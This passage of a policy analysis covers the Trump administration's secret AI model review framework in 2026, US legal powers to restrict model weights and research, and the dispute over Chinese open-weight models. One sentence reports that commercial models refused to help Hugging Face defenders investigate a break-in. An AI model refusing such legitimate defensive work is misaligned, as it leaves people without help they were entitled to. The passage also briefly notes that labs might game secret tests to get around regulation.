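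The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because the government reviews models that a lab can still fix or withdraw but not open models, which nobody can recall. As with Biden's export rule, a lab could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, but saving 30 days is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to do so. The exemption does spare smaller American developers a burdensome process, and their open models have usually trailed the best closed ones.

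Some of those developers still worried about being left out, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Companies working with open weights also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exemption saves them time, but they could lose customers because of it, particularly if banks or agencies begin to treat the review as a mark of quality.

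### Why the text is secret

Trump's June order made the test classified but did not classify the framework. When Axios asked about publishing the framework, a White House official said that even if things were unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that national security was at stake and that the framework was still evolving.

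There is a good reason to keep the test secret. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that labs might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. Knowing the questions would make that easier. But this doesn't justify hiding who conducts the review, how long it can take or how a lab can challenge the result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, made the same distinction and saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

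Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The signatories of their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders also could not tell whether the framework prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

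Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, had sued on September 1 for the text and the names of participating companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the government still declined to produce the key documents. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

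The White House official had suggested in August that the framework was unclassified, but the government now withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Either the government had classified some of the text later or the official had spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemption claim by November 6.

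The government also withheld a draft executive order from May that it identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, so the public could not read the administration's legal reasoning either.

### How later launches went

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the first model the company rated Critical for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, yet it was released with less visible interference.

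Astra went first to organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The day before the launch, Altman called the review a "productive process", Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported. He was speaking at a G20 event where Lutnick interviewed him. Both executives had a reason to be polite about officials who might review their next model, but Brockman's statement is specific, and making it would have been an unnecessary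 risk if it were false.

If he was right, the remaining limits on Astra did not come from changes officials requested during the review. OpenAI's own safety rules required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, which may fully explain the limits. But OpenAI had also spent the summer learning what officials wanted, so it could have built some of the limits into its plan before anyone asked. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

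Officials also continued to influence early access elsewhere. The government's emails about trusted partners run until September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't identify the models or labs involved, so the emails may concern Astra's restricted hacking abilities or another company's model.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Because the framework is secret, the releases don't show whether officials reviewed the models, or whether they delayed, limited or changed them.

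### Whether this is licensing

No US law required OpenAI to get a license before launching GPT-5.6 to the American public. Critics argue that the government created much the same effect by combining requests with the threat of an order.

People on the left and right made this argument. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, objected that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. R Street's Adam Thierer told Nolan that the result would be more "arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's AI policy.

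They feared different consequences. Conner worried mainly about favoritism. He imagined officials secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list of partners would make such favoritism hard to detect.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was more worried about competition with China. After Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July, he warned that other countries would ignore any American rules that slowed American labs, CNBC reported. Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, since a lab is worth less if officials can delay its best product.

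The White House pointed out that Trump's order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. PBS reported that when Trump signed the order, the White House also said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach and called the order "a step in the right direction", though he disliked its vague criteria for choosing models.

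The main disagreement is over what would happen to a lab that refused. Anthropic had refused a request in June and was promptly ordered to stop giving foreigners access to its models. Conner argued that OpenAI must have noticed. OpenAI was already cooperating before that order, so fear of similar treatment can't explain its whole approach, but it may explain why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it had not expected and openly disliked.

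For GPT-5.6, the process worked much like a license. OpenAI submitted the model, changed it during talks with officials, and waited for a positive response before the general launch. The process lacked some protections that a formal license normally provides, such as published requirements and a way to appeal. The comparison to a license is weaker for Astra, because officials reportedly asked for no changes. It is also unclear what a lab would risk by refusing to join the August framework, because the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it.

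### Proposals to put the power into law

Many critics of the process still wanted the government to have some power over dangerous models. Conner thought even the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government disclosed the action and the company could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overturn the restriction. He wanted the same protections to apply to restrictions on open-weight models.

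A temporary power would let officials act within hours and defend their evidence afterward. It would suit closed models best, because a lab can restore a service if the concern proves unfounded. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use the power before publication, when they would have no evidence of misuse to show a court.

Some people in the industry also wanted formal rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, the head of the AI subscription service Every, thought government involvement was important if officials could balance safety with broad access.

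By August members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner called the bills early attempts to address some of these problems. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Nolan that this oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

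This would be a substantial change from Trump's order, which lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. Civilian oversight could still draw on technical expertise, since CAISI, part of a civilian department, had tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. But the reviewers would still need classified information about foreign hackers and weaknesses in government systems, so Congress could publish the rules and keep some of the evidence secret.

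## What the US government can lawfully order a lab to withhold

Officials who want a lab to withhold something don't need a new law, but they have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The most useful is export control, which gives them considerable power over weights that a lab keeps private. They have much less power over weights or research that a lab is about to publish, because the export rules exempt published information and the First Amendment protects freedom of speech.

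### Export orders to a single company

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by writing a public rule, which can take months. It can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

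Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to foreigners inside the United States. It doesn't cover object code, the version that a computer runs. A company could make a deemed export by accident, so Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for internal tools that automatically send foreign employees' requests to a controlled model.

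Rozenshtein distinguished three things that Commerce might try to control.

| Target of the control | Who would lose access | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and partners abroad who would receive a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control doesn't affect them |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who would get those answers | The June letter named whole models, not kinds of answers |
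| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Using an online service may not be an export |

The claim that any use is an export is the most doubtful. A foreign user of Fable 5 gets answers to requests but never receives the weights or code. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

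The government can reply that export controls have always covered intangible technology, as Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. It can also cite the risk of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though programmers can, with great effort, work backward from it to source code. Distillation also takes a very large number of requests, so it is a better reason to block suspicious accounts than to cut off every foreigner.

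In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests members doubted that existing law already covered such use. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, but renting a chip is different from querying a model.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic order on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Such lawsuits are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the rules, exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

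The government might also be able to use the Treasury Department's sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable's answers fit that description.

### The exemption for published information

Biden's export rule left out open weights under a broad exemption. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, applies it to unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting the material on a public website is enough. Meta offered its original LLaMA release only to approved applicants, so it probably wouldn't have qualified.

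The exemption also lets researchers send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors or the organizers of an open conference, as long as the researchers intend it to become public if accepted.

A related exemption covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a company loses this exemption when it decides to keep the results proprietary. A lab that hides its training methods for commercial reasons therefore brings them under the export rules. It doesn't automatically need a license to share them with foreign staff, but Commerce can require one. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4's methods secret gave the government more legal power over them than it had over the published GPT-3 methods.

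*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the exemption for published weights an "effectively unsolvable" problem. That seems too strong. BIS already controls some encryption software, and files that let a machine make a gun, even when they are on the public internet. It could try to write a similar rule for weights.

Commerce might also send a letter just before a release. The rule exempts technology that "has been made available to the public", and each side could find support in that wording. The lab would argue that posting the weights publishes them and so makes them exempt, while the government would argue that the upload itself exports technology that is still unpublished.

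Any new restriction would need clear legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency actions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that no agency has authority to restrict the publication of weights in general. They doubted that the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make labs report large training runs, could provide that authority, because Congress designed it to secure supplies for national defense. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise saw little legal room to regulate open-weight models. But judges tend to give the executive more freedom on national security, so a restriction limited to a demonstrably dangerous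 model might survive in court.

### Patent secrecy and nuclear secrets

The government can forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, but only if they apply for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office issues a secrecy order when a defense agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security. An inventor who then discloses the invention can go to prison. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device. The government lifted it within months after he and his university protested.

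A secrecy order could cover an AI training method, but a lab can easily avoid one by not applying for a patent. A patent would make the method public, so a lab that wants to keep it secret has little reason to seek one. A lab that wants to share the method can post a paper instead.

US law goes much further with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about their design, manufacture and use from the moment it exists, even when a private researcher produces it without government money. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A model that gave someone restricted details of a bomb's design could raise problems under this law, but the law doesn't cover ordinary AI research.

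The president can't simply classify a lab's paper, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can classify the results of their own tests of a model and forbid lab employees with security clearances from revealing them, but they can't classify what the lab discovered independently.

Mark and Scher suggest that Congress could create a similar system for AI research. They acknowledge that it would be harder to enforce, because people who learn an AI technique may be able to use it on ordinary computers, while building a bomb requires scarce nuclear material. Training a frontier model still takes many expensive chips, so secrecy might work better for methods that only the largest developers can use.

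### Prior restraint, from the hydrogen bomb to encryption

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later courts have used his words as a test.

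In 1979 federal judge Robert Warren decided that the government had met this test and blocked The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. Warren reasoned that a nuclear war would end both the right to life and the right to free speech. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

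The Progressive case gives officials only weak support for suppressing AI research. It was one trial judge's decision, nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, and the order became useless when someone else published the same information. The government now has better evidence of AI's dangers than it had a few years ago, such as tests in which models completed simulated cyberattacks, but it would still have to show that a particular paper would cause serious harm almost immediately.

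Two cases about encryption are closer to the dispute over weights. In the 1990s the government required a license to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method along with its source code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel did not extend this protection to object code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding.

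Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing code without a license, but would need one to export the programs in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

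Courts have since upheld several restrictions on software because the restrictions targeted what the software does rather than the ideas it expresses. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

### Whether weights are speech

The legal status of weights is still unclear, as Vagle (2026) noted in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher similarly compared weights to object code, since nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one.

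But a music file is also a list of numbers that only a machine can play, and the First Amendment still protects the song. It probably matters more whether the weights express something the lab wants to communicate. A training program sets the individual numbers, and the lab may not know what most of them do.

Those who see weights as speech emphasize the choices behind them. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because of what they are made from and what they model. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) compares a lab's choices of training data, goals and safeguards to the editorial choices of social media companies, which the Supreme Court protected in 2024. This is a good argument against a law dictating what a model may say about politics, but a weaker one against restricting a model because it can break into computer networks.

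Treating weights like object code may make them easier for officials to restrict under the First Amendment, but it could also weaken export controls. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, so a lab could argue that it may show its weights to a foreign engineer in the United States without a license. Sending them abroad would still be an export.

A research paper has the strongest protection, because it explains ideas to people in words and equations. Mark and Scher think commercial research might get somewhat less than academic work. Even so, the government would probably have to meet the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case to stop a lab from publishing one.

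A court reviewing a restriction on publishing weights might focus on what the model can do. The government would then need an important reason for the restriction and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing one model that had proved useful for making biological weapons could pass this test more easily than a ban on publishing every model above a certain size.

If a court treated weights as fully protected speech, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher think the government could still meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered help given directly to the groups and left people free to speak independently. Publishing weights for everyone is more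 like independent speech.

Access through a service raises the different question of whether a model's answers are protected speech, because the user receives those answers instead of the model's weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the answers are poorly described as communication from one person to another. The law professor Salib agrees that they are not protected speech, but thinks limits on them deserve some scrutiny, as limits on loudspeakers do, because people use models to speak and learn. Barthold would protect the answers themselves, on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source. On his view, Americans who lost access to Fable 5 in June had a constitutional complaint even though the order named only foreigners.

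A licensing system for models would have a better chance in court than a ban. When officials license speech, courts require clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and proof from the government that a refusal is justified. Vagle wants any system for licensing weights to include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The secret review framework of August 2026 would be hard to defend under these requirements if it became compulsory.

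### When an official objects to a paper

Suppose Wren, a fictional lab, finds a training method that cuts the cost of building a model by three-quarters and plans to present it at an open conference. A Commerce Department official objects because Chinese labs could use the method.

The official has few ways to stop the presentation. If Wren had applied for a patent, a defense agency could seek a secrecy order. If Wren had developed the method under a contract that let the government review its papers, officials could enforce the contract. Otherwise, Commerce could send an is-informed letter restricting private transfers of the method, such as those to Wren's London office. The letter would not apply to the conference paper unless BIS first narrowed the exemption for published information.

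The official could still ask Wren to wait six months, leave out the settings that make the method work, or let government experts read the paper first. Before agreeing to a review, Wren would want to know what controls might result. Under BIS's *Part 734*, research that a lab voluntarily submits for review still counts as intended for publication when the lab releases it in line with the review "and any resulting controls".

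The government could also ask a judge to block the paper. The judge would consider how serious the harm would be, how soon it would follow, and whether other labs already knew the method. A narrower order, such as one removing two pages, might be enough. Wren would probably win, because a Chinese lab would need months to adapt the method and train a model before anyone could misuse the result. The government would have a better case if the paper gave exact instructions for making an existing model help build a biological weapon.

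### Requests backed by threats

A request avoids most of these obstacles. The official doesn't need a statute or proof that would satisfy a judge, and the lab has no formal order to challenge. Wren might agree because it wants government contracts or fears a letter about its next model. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 although it disliked the arrangement.

The Constitution limits such requests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban the books, but it mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited the distributor to check what he had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the lists.

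The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group said New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade people but may not threaten to use their powers to suppress speech. Courts look at the official's authority, the wording of the request, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient understood it as a threat.

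A lab could argue that it had reason to feel threatened by citing the Anthropic episode, in which a refused request became an order within hours. The government would reply that its concern was the model's capabilities, not the content of its output, and that warning a company about a lawful order is not coercion. The lab's case would therefore be strongest if the government sought to withhold a research paper, and weaker if it sought to restrict access to a hacking tool.

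Researchers or customers who wanted the withheld material would have more trouble suing than the lab would. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states said federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they had not shown that officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own policies and reasons for removing posts. A court could likewise find that an AI lab that profits from secrecy had its own reasons for withholding material. The lab knows best what officials told it, but it may not want to sue the people reviewing its next model.

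## July to December 2026, the dispute over Chinese and American open-weight models

In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately urging the US government to restrict free Chinese models that competed with their own. The same month, more than 200 companies, including OpenAI, signed a public letter against restricting open weights.

### How Kimi K3 revived plans for restrictions

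On July 16 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by July 27, as Woodward and Rogoyski noted. Moonshot rated K3 above every competitor in general ability except Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Within a day K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models that build websites, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). K3 was much weaker than the best closed models at hacking, an ability few businesses need.

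White House officials said Moonshot had stolen K3's abilities by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). If they meant Fable 5, Moonshot could have used its answers only late in K3's training, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot unveiled K3.

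On July 20 Axios reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to keep American companies from using Chinese models. Officials had considered at least four measures in 2025, according to *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a summary of the Axios report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

| Measure considered in 2025 | How it could discourage use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist | Americans would need a license to supply the labs with controlled technology | It mainly restricts what Americans send to a lab, not what they download from it |
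| Public warnings from the NSA and the national cyber director | Companies might fear a security breach or official disapproval | Companies could ignore them |
| An executive order making companies guarantee a Chinese model's security and accept liability for data leaks | Using a free model would become a legal risk | No company can guarantee that a model is secure |
| A Commerce Department rule based on its powers over technology supply chains | The department could forbid certain uses | Anyone can download the weights and rename the model |

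SiliconANGLE reported that listing the labs would have effectively banned American companies from using their models without a license. That seems too strong, because Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still openly used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in in July 2026.

In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) thought an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. A ban might still work on large companies, which have lawyers and can't easily hide what they use, but it would do little to stop criminals.

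In 2025, officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped the supply-chain rule. Some of them, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, so supporters of restrictions faced less resistance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that they were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. A source close to the government told Axios that a leading lab or its allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months, but did not say which labs.

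It's hard to tell from these accounts what either company requested, because a lab could be said to favor restrictions whether it asked for safety tests, action against distillation or a ban. OpenAI had made one relevant request in writing, in March 2025, when it suggested that the United States could require data centers in trusted countries to avoid Chinese models that created security risks.

OpenAI's public position in July was milder. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for quickly evaluating new models and managing their risks, and saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within it. OpenAI did not explain what the framework would require of an open model.

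David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. On July 19 he wrote on X that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly when measured by model revenue.

The two labs had a financial motive, because a company that can run K3 cheaply has less reason to pay for Fable 5. But a lab can sincerely believe in a rule it profits from. Anthropic had recently endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent safety tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those requirements. The stricter bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic, which counts somewhat against Sacks's charge, although a company of Anthropic's size can afford the tests more easily than a startup can.

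### The companies' letter

On Friday, July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter defending open weights. It initially had 25 corporate signatories, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face among them. OpenAI and Google joined on Saturday, and the list soon passed 200 companies, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Many were startups, and the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also signed. Anthropic did not sign. SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* also mentions a letter with 1,300 signatures from supporters of open models.

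Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the companies argued that open weights let customers use cheap, specialized models for ordinary tasks and save the most expensive ones for hard problems. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. The companies conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

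They also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and said officials should not confuse it with unlawful copying, which they proposed to address through targeted laws and contracts. Labs often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it made smaller versions of R1, so a broad rule against distillation could restrict developers who had not copied anyone else's model.

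The letter did not mention China or Moonshot, so OpenAI could sign it and still support action against particular Chinese models, especially any it believed had copied its own. If OpenAI was also lobbying against open weights in general, as Sacks suspected, its signature was misleading.

The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. The Decoder noted that many of the letter's supporters wanted to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, which also signed, has a large investment in Anthropic, but it rents out computers on which customers can run open models.

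### Anthropic's answer

On July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reduce either of the dangers that worried him most.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. It could do so even if it never published the weights and no American company used them. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trained in secret and gave only to the army and security services. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban on business use would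 not stop them, because they were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

This is a strong argument that a ban is a poor defense against misuse. It doesn't address the danger to companies that come to depend on a Chinese model or use one with hidden flaws.

Amodei wanted the United States to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He believed that Chinese labs could not overtake American ones without American chips, but that distillation could bring them within a few months of the leaders. The first two measures would also weaken Anthropic's competitors, so the company had a self-interested reason to support them in addition to its stated fears.

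Mandatory testing could stop some open releases without an explicit ban. For example, a model that can help design a dangerous virus might pass as a service run by its developer, with filters that block such requests, but fail as open weights because users could remove the safeguards. A regulator could defend that result if the danger was real, but the developer still couldn't publish the weights. Amodei wanted to use tests to determine whether open models were riskier and whether developers could reduce the risk. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

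Testing only in the United States would not be enough, because a foreign lab could publish an untested model for anyone to use. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. In September, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which give them a place to discuss such tests.

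### Whether open access helps defenders

Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not about security. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses if the weights are public. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the signatories' position, because commercial models refused to help the defenders. In late July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with about 70 partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Palantir, and cited defenders' use of Chinese open-weight models. The members plan to build and share open models and tools for defending computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join.

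Amodei's main example came from biology. He feared that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

Both sides may be right about their own examples. A programmer who finds a software flaw can sometimes fix it in an afternoon and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can immunize millions of people that quickly. Open access could therefore favor defenders in computer security and attackers in biology. That would support treating models according to their abilities, for example by removing dangerous biological information from the training data before publishing a model that is good at programming.

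Amodei wanted rigorous tests before release to settle the question, but tests of a model can't settle it alone, because the answer also depends on how quickly defenders act, as in Commey's calculation.

### Thinking Machines' proposal for staged release

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, proposed a middle course in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, a developer would first offer a model through an API that it monitored, then widen access in stages, up to publishing the weights, taking each step only if the evidence supported it.

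OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, mainly by publishing larger and larger versions. The proposal would instead start with a monitored service, which would let the developer see attempted misuse before anyone could download the weights. It needs no new law, so a lab could adopt it immediately.

The final decision to publish the model is still difficult because it is irreversible. The monitored service shows only how people use the model while its safeguards work, and a patient criminal might wait for the download. The developer would also need to test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

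Competition makes it harder to decide when to publish. If another lab publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, waiting prevents less harm and the cautious lab loses customers. A lab could then reasonably publish sooner, but if every lab reasons this way, the least patient lab determines how soon the others publish.

### What Washington did

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones. Officials also discussed limits on government purchases and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026). One source told Axios that such measures could still scare American companies away from Chinese models.

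Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese labs. But the US government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office regarded Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reported that US officials were considering sanctions and trade restrictions against the developers they accused of distillation. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on July 27 and threatened countermeasures.

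A sanction for distillation punishes a lab for how it made a model, whereas a safety rule restricts what the model can do, so the government would need different evidence for each. Records of fraudulent accounts could show that a lab had copied an American model, but not that the resulting model was dangerous. Advocates of open models also feared that officials would restrict developers who had worked independently.

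Case-by-case action would at least leave researchers with most of the models they use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

In August the White House published a strategy naming 15 critical areas of technology. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that the 24-page strategy never mentions open weights. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had praised their strategic value. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

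In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, which House investigators later used in their inquiry into Chinese models. An advisory doesn't prohibit anything, but a company that ignores one may find it harder to defend itself after a breach. Also in September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

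If OpenAI and Anthropic did lobby for broad restrictions, they had little success that summer. Both commented on the draft of the August review framework, and Anthropic publicly asked the government to test open and closed models alike, but the final version exempted open models. Officials could also have considered restrictions without being lobbied, since some had their own security concerns and had been looking for ways to restrict Chinese models since 2025.

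### The House report of November 20

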